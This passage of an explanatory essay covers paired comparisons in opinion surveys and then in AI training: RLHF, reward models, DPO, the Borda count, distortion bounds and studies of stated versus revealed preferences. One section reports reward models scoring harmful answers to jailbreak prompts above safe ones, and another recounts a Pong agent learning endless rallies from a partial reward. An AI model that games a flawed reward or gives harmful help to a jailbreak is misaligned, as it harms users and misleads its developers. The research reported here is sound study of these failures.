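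The researchers then placed people along a single line according to these implied choices. People who gave priority to gay and transgender rights, income inequality and the environment were at one end, and those who chose morality, the military and terrorism were at the other. A person's place on the line correctly predicted 83% of their implied choices in 2016, compared with about 67% for always guessing the more popular issue in each pair.

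People's priorities were related to their party and their vote even after the researchers accounted for their opinions on policy. Someone with perfectly centrist opinions would lean Democratic if they had liberal priorities and Republican if they had conservative ones. Opinions still mattered more than priorities. In 2016, 28% of people had opinions left of average and priorities right of average, or the reverse, and their votes were harder to predict.

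Hare and Lupton consider rankings the better measure because they prevent people from calling every issue extremely important. But they reached similar conclusions when they repeated the analysis with ordinary ratings. They compared each person's ratings with one another and ignored ties, so someone who rated health above taxes counted as choosing health. Ratings may already contain much of the information that ranking is supposed to add, as long as people don't give everything the same score.

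Voters may also adopt their priorities from their party. Hare and Lupton checked this using repeated surveys of the same Americans. People's priorities in 2011 still predicted their party and vote in 2016, after accounting for their opinions. That makes it less likely that people simply adjusted their priorities to suit the current candidate, but a longtime Republican could have acquired Republican priorities well before 2011.

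These results are about a general outlook built from many answers, and they don't show whether someone's top issue decides their vote. Johns provides more direct evidence. He found that many people gave no special weight to the issue they named in an open question, but he had no ranking from the same people for comparison.

### Asking the same people again

People's priorities also changed little across the repeated interviews. Hare and Lupton divided people into five equal groups by their position on the line in 2011, 2016 and 2019. Few people changed groups over the eight years, and most of those who did moved only to an adjacent group.

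This is good evidence against the idea that people invent their priorities from nothing each time, but a score based on many ratings can be stable even if the separate ratings are not. Suppose fifteen ratings all reflect the same outlook, and everything else that affects them changes at random. If each rating correlates at only 0.3 with the same rating years later, the average of all fifteen would still correlate at about 0.87. People could therefore keep the same outlook for years and name a different top issue every time.

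How stable open answers appear depends on how they are coded. *Categorizing Topics Versus Inferring Attitudes* tested its method for inferring attitudes on people who answered the same open questions several times, including one about the most important problem. The inferred attitudes were more consistent over time than narrow categories coded by hand or topics assigned by a language model. Some of the apparent instability of open answers therefore comes from counting two expressions of the same concern as different answers.

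Paired comparisons also look steadier because people are more likely to repeat an answer by chance when they have only two to choose from than when an open question allows many. In Mitic and colleagues' study, people made the same choice on 79% of repeated pairs. Correcting for chance as kappa does gives (0.79 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.58. If 55% of people repeated their answer to an open question and 16% would do so by chance, the corrected figure would be 0.46. The gap between the two methods would then shrink from 0.24 to 0.12.

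Mitic and colleagues also repeated their pairs within one survey, while researchers usually repeat open questions months later, when the country's problems may have changed. A fair comparison would ask the same people both kinds of question twice, with the same interval between. Even then, the format with more consistent answers wouldn't necessarily be more accurate, because people can give the same misleading answer twice.

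### When the question resembles the choice

Asking investors whether they would pay higher fees for a sustainable fund would probably predict the portfolio choice in Wekhof's study very well, because it is almost the same question. A format that makes people trade one thing against another has a similar advantage whenever the behaviour is also a trade-off, so its success may show only that the two tasks are alike.

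This could explain part of Cavaillé and colleagues' results, since dividing credits between policies is somewhat like dividing $100 between yourself and a campaign. It explains the abortion comments less convincingly, since those took time and effort. Hare and Lupton's question has the same problem, because they asked people which issues mattered most in choosing a candidate and then used the answers to explain which candidate those people chose.

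How investors are asked about their expectations affects how well their answers predict what they choose. Bauer, Dong and Jiao (2025), in *Sustainability Preferences*, found that ordinary ratings of expected returns failed to predict how people invested, but answers from two methods with financial incentives did. Berlin School of Economics' *The Secret to Predicting Investment Decisions Is in the Question Itself* describes a study in which people forecast either the stock market's total change over ten years or its average yearly growth. Forecasts of the total were more pessimistic but predicted investment choices about twice as strongly. Both questions asked for a forecast of the same market, so answers can differ in predictive power even when the question format is the same.

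The evidence is reasonably strong that the vote budget outperforms plain ratings on gun control and immigration, and that priorities are linked to votes. But neither result shows that paired comparisons predict behaviour better than open answers. An investor can tick both sustainability and low fees on a checklist, and a voter can use a vote budget to cast four votes on each of two policies. A strict paired comparison would make them pick one and wouldn't record how strongly they prefer it. The choices between candidates in Hanretty, Lauderdale and Vivyan's study also force a trade-off, but they can't independently test the importance scores because the scores were derived from them.

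Two measures can also predict different things without either being wrong. *Reassessing Qualitative Self-Assessments and Experimental Validation* (Chapman, Ortoleva and colleagues, 2025) compared people's descriptions of themselves with choices that had real stakes. The descriptions were related to behaviour, but those relationships were unrelated to how people made the choices. Self-descriptions may therefore capture something that a choice task misses.

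Open answers may predict what people pay attention to. Haaland and colleagues explain that economists already use them to measure what people notice and remember. Someone who names immigration unprompted may be more likely to read about it, argue about it or join a protest, even if they would choose cheaper food over lower immigration. The comments on Senate bills couldn't test this because the researchers told people which bills to write about, whereas most people who start a petition or turn up at a march have to think of the issue themselves.

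## How paired comparisons train AI systems

Pollsters use paired comparisons to produce a ranking, while AI developers use them to change how a system behaves. Developers pay or recruit people, known as annotators, to say which of two chatbot answers is better, and then train the chatbot to give more answers like the ones they chose. The way developers combine those choices therefore affects the answers that every user gets, including users who would have chosen differently.

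### Why developers ask which answer is better

Developers could instead write down what a good answer looks like, but this is hard even for simple physical tasks. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes teaching a simulated robot to do backflips. Such robots usually learn by trial and error from a formula that scores their movements, but it wasn't clear how to write one for a backflip. A person can, however, watch two short clips and say which looks more like a backflip. After 900 such choices, which took less than an hour, the robot could do repeated backflips, landing upright each time.

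Chatbot answers pose the same problem. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey of research on combining people's judgments of AI, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain that people are far better at recognising good behaviour than at specifying it, because they rely on tacit knowledge and subtle trade-offs. Developers who use comparisons assume that people know more about what they want than they can write down, while supporters of open-ended questions trust people to say what matters in their own words.

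Annotators could instead score each answer out of ten. Christiano and colleagues preferred comparisons mainly because people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores. They also tested comparisons against scores with a computer giving the feedback instead of a person. On the robot tasks, comparisons worked much better than scores, probably because the scores varied so much in size. On Atari video games, neither was consistently better.

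### From a choice to a trained chatbot

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It usually starts with a language model that has already learned from example answers written by people, and then has four steps:

1. The model writes two answers to the same prompt, which is a user's question or instruction.
2. An annotator picks the better answer.
3. Developers use many such choices to train a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a score, called its reward. Answers that people would choose should score higher.
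4. The first model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and developers adjust the first model so that its scores rise. They subtract a penalty if it drifts too far from where it started.

The third step uses the Bradley-Terry model, with rewards in place of strengths (a reward is the logarithm of a strength). The predicted chance that an annotator chooses one answer over another depends on the gap between their rewards:

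P(chosen beats rejected) = σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Training reduces a quantity called the loss, which is large when the reward model gave a low probability to what the annotator actually did:

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

Suppose the chosen answer has a reward of 1.2 and the rejected one 0.4. The gap is 0.8, so the reward model predicts this choice with a probability of 69%, and the loss is −log 0.69, or 0.37. If the annotator had picked the other answer, the probability would have been 31% and the loss 1.17. Training on a comparison raises the chosen answer's reward relative to the rejected one's, and the change is larger when the model gave that choice a lower probability. If 70 out of 100 annotators choose the same answer, the average loss is lowest when that answer's reward is higher by log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85, which gives a predicted probability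 of 70%.

In a survey, researchers calculate a separate strength for each issue from the comparisons involving it. A reward model instead calculates an answer's score from its text, so it can score answers that nobody has compared. Halpern and colleagues point out that this requires a lot of generalization, since developers apply judgments from a small group of annotators to new answers, new prompts and a much larger population of users.

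In the fourth step, developers look for the model that maximises the average of

r(y) − β log[π(y)/π₀(y)]

Here π(y) is the probability that the model in training gives answer y, π₀(y) is the probability that the original model gives it, and β sets the size of the penalty. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only for answers like those it learned from, and without a penalty the model in training might give the same high-scoring answer every time.

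The best possible solution has a simple form. The new probability of each answer is proportional to π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β). Suppose the original model gives only the two answers in the example, each half the time:

| Penalty (β) | How often the trained model gives the answer with the higher reward |
|---|---|
| 2 | 60% |
| 1 | 69% |
| 0.4 | 88% |
| 0.1 | 99.97% |

When the penalty weight β is 1, the chatbot gives the better-liked answer as often as annotators would choose it. Lowering β to 0.1 makes the chatbot give that answer almost every time, even though 31% of annotators would have picked the other one. A weak penalty can therefore turn a moderate majority among annotators into near-uniform behaviour.

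### Video games and the first instruction-following models

The early experiments needed few comparisons. Christiano and colleagues' annotators watched pairs of clips lasting one or two seconds and spent three to five seconds on each choice. They could also call the clips equal or say they couldn't compare them. Simulated robots trained on 700 comparisons nearly matched robots trained on the true scoring formula in most tasks. The Atari games took 5,500 comparisons, with more mixed results.

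In one robot task, human feedback clearly beat the formula-based feedback, apparently because the instructions told annotators to prefer clips where the robot was standing upright. Even in this simple task, the wording of the question helped determine what the system learned.

When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the system could behave bizarrely. In the tennis-like game Pong, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless rallies. The reward model had learned only part of what mattered from the early clips, so the researchers concluded that people need to keep judging the system as its behaviour changes.

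Five years later, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method to OpenAI's language model GPT-3. About 40 contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. Ranking four answers gives six pairs and ranking nine gives 36, so the 33,000 prompts used for the reward model would have produced between 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs. But pairs from one ranking overlap heavily, so they provide less information than the same number of independent judgments. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs together as if they were independent, the reward model fitted its training data too closely and did worse on new comparisons.

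The contractors preferred the trained model's answers to those of the original GPT-3 85% of the time. They even preferred a smaller trained model's answers to GPT-3's, though it had less than a hundredth as many parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Contractors who had contributed no training data had similar preferences.

Contractors whose choices trained the model agreed with each other about 73% of the time. That could mean that 84% of them favoured the same answer in every pair, or that they all agreed on 46% of pairs and split evenly on the rest. The difference matters to a developer because only the second case includes questions that divide people evenly. The reward model predicted annotators' choices about as well as another annotator's choice would have, with 72% accuracy for people whose choices it had learned from and 70% for people whose choices it hadn't.

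Ouyang and colleagues say that they aligned the model with the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and researchers, and not with human values in general. The instructions also affected which answers the contractors preferred. During training, contractors put helpfulness first when it conflicted with other aims, but in the final evaluation they put truthfulness and harmlessness first. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) explains that RLHF improves a system when people later judge it by the same priorities it was trained on. If they use different priorities, the training may have made the answers they want less likely.

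### Skipping the reward model

Running RLHF involves several large models at once and can be unstable. Rafailov and colleagues found a shortcut, direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the chatbot on the comparisons without a separate reward model. It starts from the solution that the penalty leads to. If the best model gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β), the reward can be worked out backwards from the probabilities:

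r(y) = β log[π(y)/π₀(y)] + a constant for that prompt

The constant would be very expensive to calculate, because it depends on every answer the model could possibly give. But the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the constant cancels. Putting the rest into the usual loss gives

loss = −log σ(β log[π(chosen)/π₀(chosen)] − β log[π(rejected)/π₀(rejected)])

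When training starts, the model is identical to the original, so both ratios are 1, the predicted preference is 50% and the loss is 0.69. Suppose training then doubles the probability of the chosen answer and halves the probability of the rejected one. With β at 0.5, the difference inside the brackets is 0.5 × log 4, or 0.69. The predicted preference rises to 67% and the loss falls to 0.41.

In tests with models of up to six billion parameters, DPO controlled the sentiment of a text better than RLHF and did at least as well at summarising and single-turn dialogue. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) also describes DPO as much simpler to implement and more stable. But DPO still uses the Bradley-Terry formula, so it makes the same assumptions about people as RLHF, and any information missing from the comparisons is missing from DPO too.

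### Feedback from AI judges and automatic checks

A language model can compare the answers in place of human annotators. Rafailov and colleagues describe earlier work on harmlessness in which people supplied only a written rubric for the model to follow. Some tasks need no judge, because software can check the answer to a maths problem against the known solution or run a program to see whether it works.

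Written rules bring back some of the problems that comparisons were meant to avoid. Halpern and colleagues note that when an AI judge follows a "constitution", a set of written principles, people still have to agree on the principles, and somebody has to decide what happens when two conflict. For example, tact and complete frankness may call for different answers, and listing both principles doesn't settle which should take priority. Automatic checks avoid this disagreement only where there is a correct answer, so they can't settle how a chatbot should talk to someone who is grieving.

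Halpern and colleagues' survey, published in June 2026, still describes pairwise comparison as the typical way for annotators to express preferences. Because the survey covers theory, it doesn't measure how much of any company's training now depends on human comparisons, AI judges or automatic checks. The weaknesses of comparisons also matter for AI judges, because developers who record only which answer the judge preferred discard the same information.

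### A slight majority and a strong minority

Comparisons of AI answers, like the choice between hospital beds and shorter waits, don't record how strongly people feel. Suppose answer A is worth one point more than answer B to 55% of users, while B is worth ten points more than A to the other 45%. On average, users would be almost four points better off with B. But if everyone picks the answer they prefer, A wins 55% of the comparisons and gets the higher reward. The gap in reward is only 0.2, but with β at 0.05, a chatbot that started out giving each answer half the time would end up giving A 98% of the time.

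Paired comparisons can capture some information about the strength of preferences if people choose inconsistently. Suppose those who slightly prefer A pick it only 60% of the time, while those who strongly prefer B pick B 95% of the time. A's share of the choices then falls to 35%, and B gets the higher reward. Inconsistent answers are usually a nuisance, but they help here because people waver more when they care less. The effect is limited, because someone who already picks B 95% of the time can raise that by at most 5 percentage points, however much more they come to care.

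The problem also arises when all the choices come from one person. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, give the example of correcting an obvious spelling mistake and correcting dangerous medical advice. Almost everyone would choose the corrected answer in both cases, so the comparisons make the two improvements look equally valuable. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training method that uses only the winner of each comparison can always find the model a developer would most want.

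Training usually improves some answers at the expense of others. When Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 test comparisons during a DPO run, the average loss fell, but 27% of the prompts ended with a higher loss than they started with. Nothing in the data indicated whether those prompts were the least important ones.

### Pooled choices and the Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what a reward model learns from the combined judgments of people who differ in ways nobody recorded. They call the missing information "hidden context", which may be who the annotator was, what instructions they had, or what mood they were in.

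In one hypothetical example, a company trains a chatbot to help American students apply to college. The company asks its customers whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay their fees. If 80% of customers are well off, most of the feedback will favour other content, and the chatbot will learn to mention the grant less. Suppose reading about the grant is worth 20 points to a poorer student and minus one point to a richer student, whose time it wastes. Mentioning it would then be worth an average of 3.2 points per student, but it would lose 80% of its comparisons.

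Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, under ideal conditions, the reward model ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting score that here amounts to an answer's average win rate against all the others. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn at random with equal probability, and a reward model that can give each answer any score.

Halpern and colleagues give a short version of the proof. As with survey items, the fitted model predicts each answer's win rate correctly. The predicted rate rises with the reward, so an answer with a higher win rate must have a higher reward, regardless of why people disagree.

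A chatbot trained this way will tend towards answers that most people find acceptable. An answer that some users love and others hate would score poorly, as immigration did in the example of the hundred people. Critics of the Borda count have long complained that it favours bland options.

Developers should sometimes want a ranking that favours acceptable answers. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. They also show that the ranking matches average benefit when people's disagreements are spread the same way around every answer. It goes wrong when one answer, such as the Pell Grant, matters enormously to a few people and the other answers do not. No method can avoid this in every case, because populations with different average preferences can produce identical comparisons.

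The Borda count also rewards dishonesty. Suppose an annotator likes A best, B second and C least, and knows that B is A's closest rival. The annotator can make A more likely to come first by choosing C over B, which lowers B's win rate.

Several common practices move real systems away from the ideal result:

- Many developers collect several judgments on a pair and keep only the majority's choice. This makes a 55–45 split look the same as a unanimous one, and the ranking then depends on how many rivals an answer beats, not on the margins.
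- Language models often produce many versions of the same answer. As with the extra health items in the survey example, near-duplicates can change the rewards. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours, although someone has to define "close".
- A real reward model uses the same parameters to score every answer, so improving its fit on some comparisons can spoil others. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a simple reward model can even give the lower score to an answer that every annotator preferred.

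### Two instructions in one dataset

Differences between instructions can matter as much as differences between people. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic. Annotators had chosen the more helpful answer in half the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. A reward model trained on both halves has no information about which question the annotator was answering. This is like pooling survey answers to "Which is worse?" and "Which should the government deal with first?"

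The researchers then had reward models score pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. In each pair, one answer was safe and the other gave the harmful help.

| Reward model | Scored the harmful answer higher | Picked the more helpful answer to ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on helpfulness only | 52% | 73% |
| Trained on harmlessness only | 4% | 50% |
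| Trained on both | 25% | 68% |
| Trained on both, with a range of scores and a cautious rule | 13% | 66% |

The last row shows the proposed remedy. Instead of one score, the reward model estimates the range of scores an answer might get from different people or under different instructions. A wide range suggests disagreement. The cautious rule uses a score near the bottom of each answer's range, so an answer that is very helpful by one standard but terrible by another gets a low score.

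The improvement came from the caution, since the same model without it scored the harmful answer higher 32% of the time, worse than the ordinary reward model. Caution suits jailbreaks because a bad answer can do serious harm. It would suit the Pell Grant example less, since an answer that most students find slightly annoying might also get low scores near the bottom of its range.

### How much users can lose

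In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) calculated how bad the results of pooling could be. They define a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the average benefit users could have had to the average benefit they get. A distortion of 2 means users might get only half of what was possible.

They assume that each answer is worth between 0 and 1 to each user, and that people choose more reliably when the difference is larger:

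P(a user chooses A over B) = σ(k × (value of A − value of B))

The number k says how reliably people choose the answer they prefer. If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion lower than

(k/2) × (1 + e^(−k))/(1 − e^(−k))

An example shows where the loss comes from. Suppose k is 5, and 20% of users value one special answer at 1 and all others at 0. The remaining 80% value the special answer at 0 and all others at 0.1. When the special answer is compared with another, the minority picks it 99% of the time, and the majority, whose preference is weak, picks it 38% of the time. Overall, every answer wins half its comparisons, so nobody could tell which one was special, even with unlimited data. The special answer's average value is 0.20 and every other answer's is 0.08, so a developer who guesses wrong delivers about 40% of the possible benefit.

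The next table applies Gölz and colleagues' formulas to three values of k. The last column leaves out the penalty for drifting from the original model.

| k | Chance of choosing an answer worth 1 over an answer worth 0 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper limit on RLHF's distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

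The potential loss grows as people become more reliable, because reliable people reveal less about how much they care.

Adding the penalty can make RLHF much worse. Suppose annotators mostly compare answers A and B with a third answer, C, which the original model hardly ever gives. The rewards for A and B then depend mainly on how each does against C, rather than on whether people prefer A or B. The penalty keeps the chatbot from switching to C, so it chooses between A and B using scores that may rank them in the wrong order. In such cases RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with k. Gölz and colleagues treat DPO as equivalent to RLHF, so it has the same weakness.

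An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback achieves the lowest distortion any method can guarantee, with or without the penalty. It looks for a mix of answers that would at least tie, on average, with any other mix the penalty allows, rather than giving each answer a score. For the earlier group whose choices between A, B and C went in a circle, it would give each answer a third of the time.

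These are worst cases that the researchers constructed, and they don't show how much real users lose. An average also doesn't show who loses. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) shows that when RLHF falls short of the best average result, some people are worse off than they would have been under that result, and others may be better off. In the Pell Grant example, poorer students lose a lot and richer ones save a little time.

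### Recording how much people care

The most direct remedy is to ask annotators how strong their preference is. Whitfill and Slocum asked annotators how much they would pay to replace the worse answer with the better one, and collected judgments on more than 25,000 pairs. The annotators said this took only about 6–10% longer than just choosing the better answer.

The clearest test used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, so annotators could say which whole model they preferred. A version of DPO that used the payments favoured the annotator's preferred model 90% of the time, compared with 83% for ordinary DPO. The two methods usually agreed, but in the 48 cases where they didn't, the version with payments favoured the preferred model 92% of the time and ordinary DPO did so 33% of the time.

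When the researchers trained a full chatbot, the benefit was smaller. The method with payments favoured the better answer in 52% of new comparisons, against 51% for the method without them. Weighting each comparison by the payment widened the gap to 57% against 53%. The payment method did worse on differences of style, at 56% against 67%, as expected if it gave more weight to more important differences.

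The payments were hypothetical, and the gambling experiments showed that the prices people state can contradict their choices. Whitfill and Slocum also divided each annotator's payments by how much that person's payments varied, which stops rich or extravagant people from dominating. But it also means that someone who cares deeply about all the answers has no more influence than someone who cares little about any of them. This mattered less to Whitfill and Slocum, who were trying to capture a single developer's priorities, than it would to a company balancing its users' interests.

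Developers could also ask each person for more than one comparison. If people split evenly between two answers, they may all be indifferent or have strong and opposite views. Asking each person the same question twice, as Mitic and colleagues did with pairs of values, would help distinguish these cases. Halpern and colleagues review proofs that two comparisons per person can be enough to recover the mix of preferences in a population, if those preferences have a fairly simple structure. They also review the idea of recording how long people take to choose.

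Gölz and colleagues show that collecting several comparisons from each person doesn't allow RLHF or Nash learning to guarantee a lower distortion, because neither method uses information about which choices came from the same person.

### Different answers for different groups

*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) adapts Nash learning to take account of the groups a user belongs to, such as an age group or a profession, so a chatbot's answers can vary between users. The groups can overlap, and each person still makes only one comparison.

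The researchers tested the method on two sets of ratings. In one, 3,369 people had rated four coffees. In the other, the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 had played people of different ages and backgrounds and rated six answers to the question of why the sky is blue. The researchers used the ratings to simulate comparisons, trained on those, and then used other people's ratings to measure the benefit. The table shows the average distortion for whichever group did worst. A figure of 1.28 means the best fixed mix of coffees for that group would have given its members 28% more benefit.

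| Method | Coffees | Answers about the sky |
|---|---|---|
| Nash learning with groups | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| Nash learning for everyone together | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Picking at random | 1.12 | 1.74 |

For the coffees, the worst-off group did better under random picking than under ordinary Nash learning. Learning from everyone together raised the average benefit but lowered it for several groups. Random picking did badly on the sky question partly because two of the six answers were wrong.

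The results are promising, but the comparisons were simulated, and people's tastes in coffee are simpler than their views on what a chatbot should say. The researchers also used their own judgment to choose the coffee groups, after looking at some of the data. If the groups had been unrelated to people's preferences, the method would have had no advantage in the worst case.

Serving groups differently also works only when the answer one person gets doesn't affect anyone else. A chatbot could tell poorer students about the Pell Grant and leave it out for richer ones, if it had their financial information and they didn't mind. But it can't settle a disagreement about whether to help people make weapons by helping only those in favour, because objectors are worried about what the others will do with the help.

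## Whether comparisons of AI answers match the priorities people state

Suppose someone tells a developer that they want short, frank answers from a chatbot, but keeps choosing long, flattering ones. The developer, like the pollster, then has two conflicting accounts of what one person wants. The choices may be the better guide, because people recognise a good answer more easily than they can describe one. Or people may be choosing answers for surface qualities, such as length and flattery, that they would reject on reflection. Telling which explanation is right requires knowing both what people say they want and what the same people choose.

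### Scoring answers and comparing them

People's judgments of AI answers can conflict even when no one asks about their general priorities. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) had some annotators score single answers from 1 to 7 and others choose the better of two answers or call them equal. They combined three annotators' judgments in each format, then checked whether the scores for 500 pairs of answers implied the same result as the comparisons.

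| Result | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Both formats agreed | 41% |
| One format gave a tie and the other gave a winner | 45% |
| The formats gave opposite winners | 14% |

The two formats disagreed on about 59% of pairs, but mostly because one of them produced a tie. Some of the disagreement also came from using different people, since each format had its own 13 annotators. To measure agreement within the comparison format, Bansal and colleagues compared one annotator with the combined view of three others, counting half an agreement when only one side called a tie. Agreement was 62.7%. Scoring the two formats against each other the same way gives 63.1%, so changing the format produced about as much disagreement as changing the annotator. But combined judgments should be steadier than one person's, so the format probably had some effect of its own.

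It is unclear what that effect was. According to the paper's summary, annotators scored denser answers higher but preferred accuracy when they compared two answers. In one of its worked examples, though, the annotators who compared answers preferred the dense one, and those who scored answers marked it down.

The choice of format also affected which AI system looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on scores and another on comparisons, and used each to pick the best of 64 answers. When people judged the results by comparison, the win rate rose by 11.2 percentage points for the system trained on comparisons and by 5.3 for the one trained on scores. When people judged by scoring, it rose by about 4 points for the system trained on comparisons and about 5 for the other. A developer who uses comparisons for both training and testing may therefore overestimate how much a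 system has improved.

Language models have the same problem when they judge answers. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports widespread inconsistency between the scores they give single answers and the choices they make between two.

A newer study, *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), had 530 people talk to four AI models side by side, then rank the four conversations and rate each from 0 to 100. The conversation that a person ranked first also had their highest rating 69% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. In almost a third of cases, a person's favourite changed within minutes when only the format changed.

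People's behaviour matched their judgments much less well. They said they preferred the model they wrote to first, or wrote to most, only about 30–39% of the time. A company that inferred preference from this behaviour would often pick the wrong model.

### Stated priorities and live conversations

The 530 people had all taken part in an earlier study by Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, which was designed to link what people say they want from AI to how they judge it. In late 2023, 1,500 people born in 75 countries described in their own words how an AI system should behave and rated the importance of qualities such as factuality, safety and creativity. Each then held about six conversations on subjects they chose. Up to four models answered the first message in each conversation, and participants rated every answer on a slider. These ratings show indirectly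 which answers they preferred.

The importance ratings were only weakly related to how people later rated their favourite answers on the same qualities, and to the reasons they gave for choosing those answers. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the conversation topic, the models or the task design may explain the weak relationship.

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) reanalysed 29,347 of the answers to find out which features people had rewarded. They compared answers to the same message from the same person, so differences between people or subjects couldn't explain the results. The table shows how much the rating, on a scale from 1 to 100, changed when an answer had one standard deviation more of a feature. The last column gives the average importance, out of 100, of the quality the feature was meant to represent.

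| Feature of the answer | Change in rating | Stated importance of the matching quality |
|---|---|---|
| Length | +5.6 | Not in the survey |
| Relevance to the message | +3.7 | Helpfulness, 90 |
| Refusals and "as an AI" disclaimers | −2.1 | Not in the survey |
| Lists and headings | +1.9 | Not in the survey |
| Coherence | +1.6 | Good writing, 87 |
| Cautious phrases | +0.1 | Safety, 81 |

People said that safety was important, but cautious phrases made almost no difference to their ratings. Answers with more of these phrases didn't seem safer to the people who read them, and an answer can contain many caveats and still be dangerous. The ratings therefore don't show that people were wrong about their priorities.

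Chen and colleagues tested this by measuring the qualities in two ways. When they used features of the text, people who gave a quality higher priority did not reward the matching feature significantly more. When they used other participants' opinions of each model, they did find a link. For example, people who cared relatively more about factuality gave somewhat higher ratings to models that other people found factual. Stated priorities are therefore related to what people reward, if the researcher measures the quality as people perceive it.

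The effect was small, though. A one-standard-deviation increase in both the priority and the model's reputation for that quality added about 0.9 points to a rating, while the typical gap between the best and worst answers in a conversation was 52 points. Knowing people's priorities also didn't help predict which of two answers they would rate higher. A predictive model that ignored individual differences got 65.8% of pairs right, and none of four ways of adding the stated priorities improved on that.

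Requests about specific features were more informative. People who had asked for shorter answers in other conversations rewarded length less, and those who had asked for longer ones rewarded it more. If the pattern held at the extreme, someone who asked for shorter answers in all their other conversations would give length almost no reward. But adding this written feedback to the prediction model raised its accuracy by only 0.13 percentage points, or about one more correct prediction in 800, while improving the general model raised it by 1.11 points.

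### The reasons people give for their choices

People's explanations for individual choices have a similar limitation. PRISM participants rated how much each quality had mattered when they chose their favourite answer. Chen and colleagues found that these ratings closely matched how well participants thought the answer had performed on the same quality, but hardly matched the measurable differences between the answers. Readers also found longer answers more factual. Someone who says "I chose it because it was factual" may be describing their impression accurately without knowing that the answer's length contributed to it. They may also have made up the reason afterwards, since they rated the answer's performance and their reasons for choosing it at the same time.

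OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes how the company tried to use people's choices and their reasons to revise its Model Spec, the written rules for how its models should behave. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where people disagree about what an AI should do. They ranked four answers to each prompt, explained their ranking and wrote their own criteria for a good answer. OpenAI then had a language model rank the same answers according to the Spec.

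People agreed with that model about 80% of the time. If this figure counts pairs of answers, random rankings would agree on 50%. The 80% figure measures whether people's choices matched OpenAI's rules, not the priorities they stated themselves. The model had also learned from earlier data on human preferences, which may have brought its rankings closer to people's choices than the text of the Spec alone would have.

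The written reasons helped researchers work out what a disagreement meant. In one method, a researcher read people's responses, proposed a change to the Spec, and had a language model check whether the reasons supported it. For one conversation, the researcher inferred that people would want the AI to recognise an indirect sign of suicidal intent, which an automated method missed. OpenAI didn't ask participants whether they agreed with the final proposals. It also acknowledges that people judged answers in isolation, so they might, for example, have preferred an answer that allowed erotica without considering the safety of children who use the same system.

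### Letting a language model ask the questions

A chatbot can also ask people what they want before it acts, which Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) call generative elicitation in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*. They had GPT-4 question people for up to five minutes, basing each question on the answers so far. Depending on the version, it asked open questions, such as which hobbies someone enjoyed and why, asked yes-or-no questions, or made up examples for people to judge. GPT-4 then used the conversation to predict the person's decisions in new cases.

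The fairest test against fixed examples involved recommending articles. Some people spent the time saying whether they would read existing news articles, which the researchers picked at random or chose to cover a range of subjects. GPT-4's predictions were significantly better when it had asked people open questions instead. Knowing that someone would read an article doesn't show why. Li and colleagues point out that someone who likes tennis articles might follow professional tennis or want to improve their own serve, and asking them can show which.

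The researchers also tested opinions about when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread and which email addresses a website should accept. In all three subjects, yes-or-no questions produced better predictions than a paragraph people wrote without help, though the difference for stealing bread could have been due to chance. People may therefore have useful things to say that they don't think of until someone asks. Each method had only 20 to 30 people per subject. Each person used only one method, so the study can't show whether someone's answers to open questions conflicted with their judgments of examples.

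The fixed examples were single articles, not pairs. *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (2024) reports that open questions did far better than pairs when a language model made the predictions. However, replacing the language model with a statistical model designed for pairs improved predictions even more, and that model couldn't use open answers. The best format may therefore depend on how the developer can use the responses.

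### Forced moral choices

Paired comparisons are harder to interpret when both options are terrible. The Moral Machine, a website launched in 2016, collected millions of choices about whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare, such as a child or an elderly person. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) describes using an average of about 14 choices per voter to build a model of each one, so that the voters' predicted choices could be counted as votes on new dilemmas.

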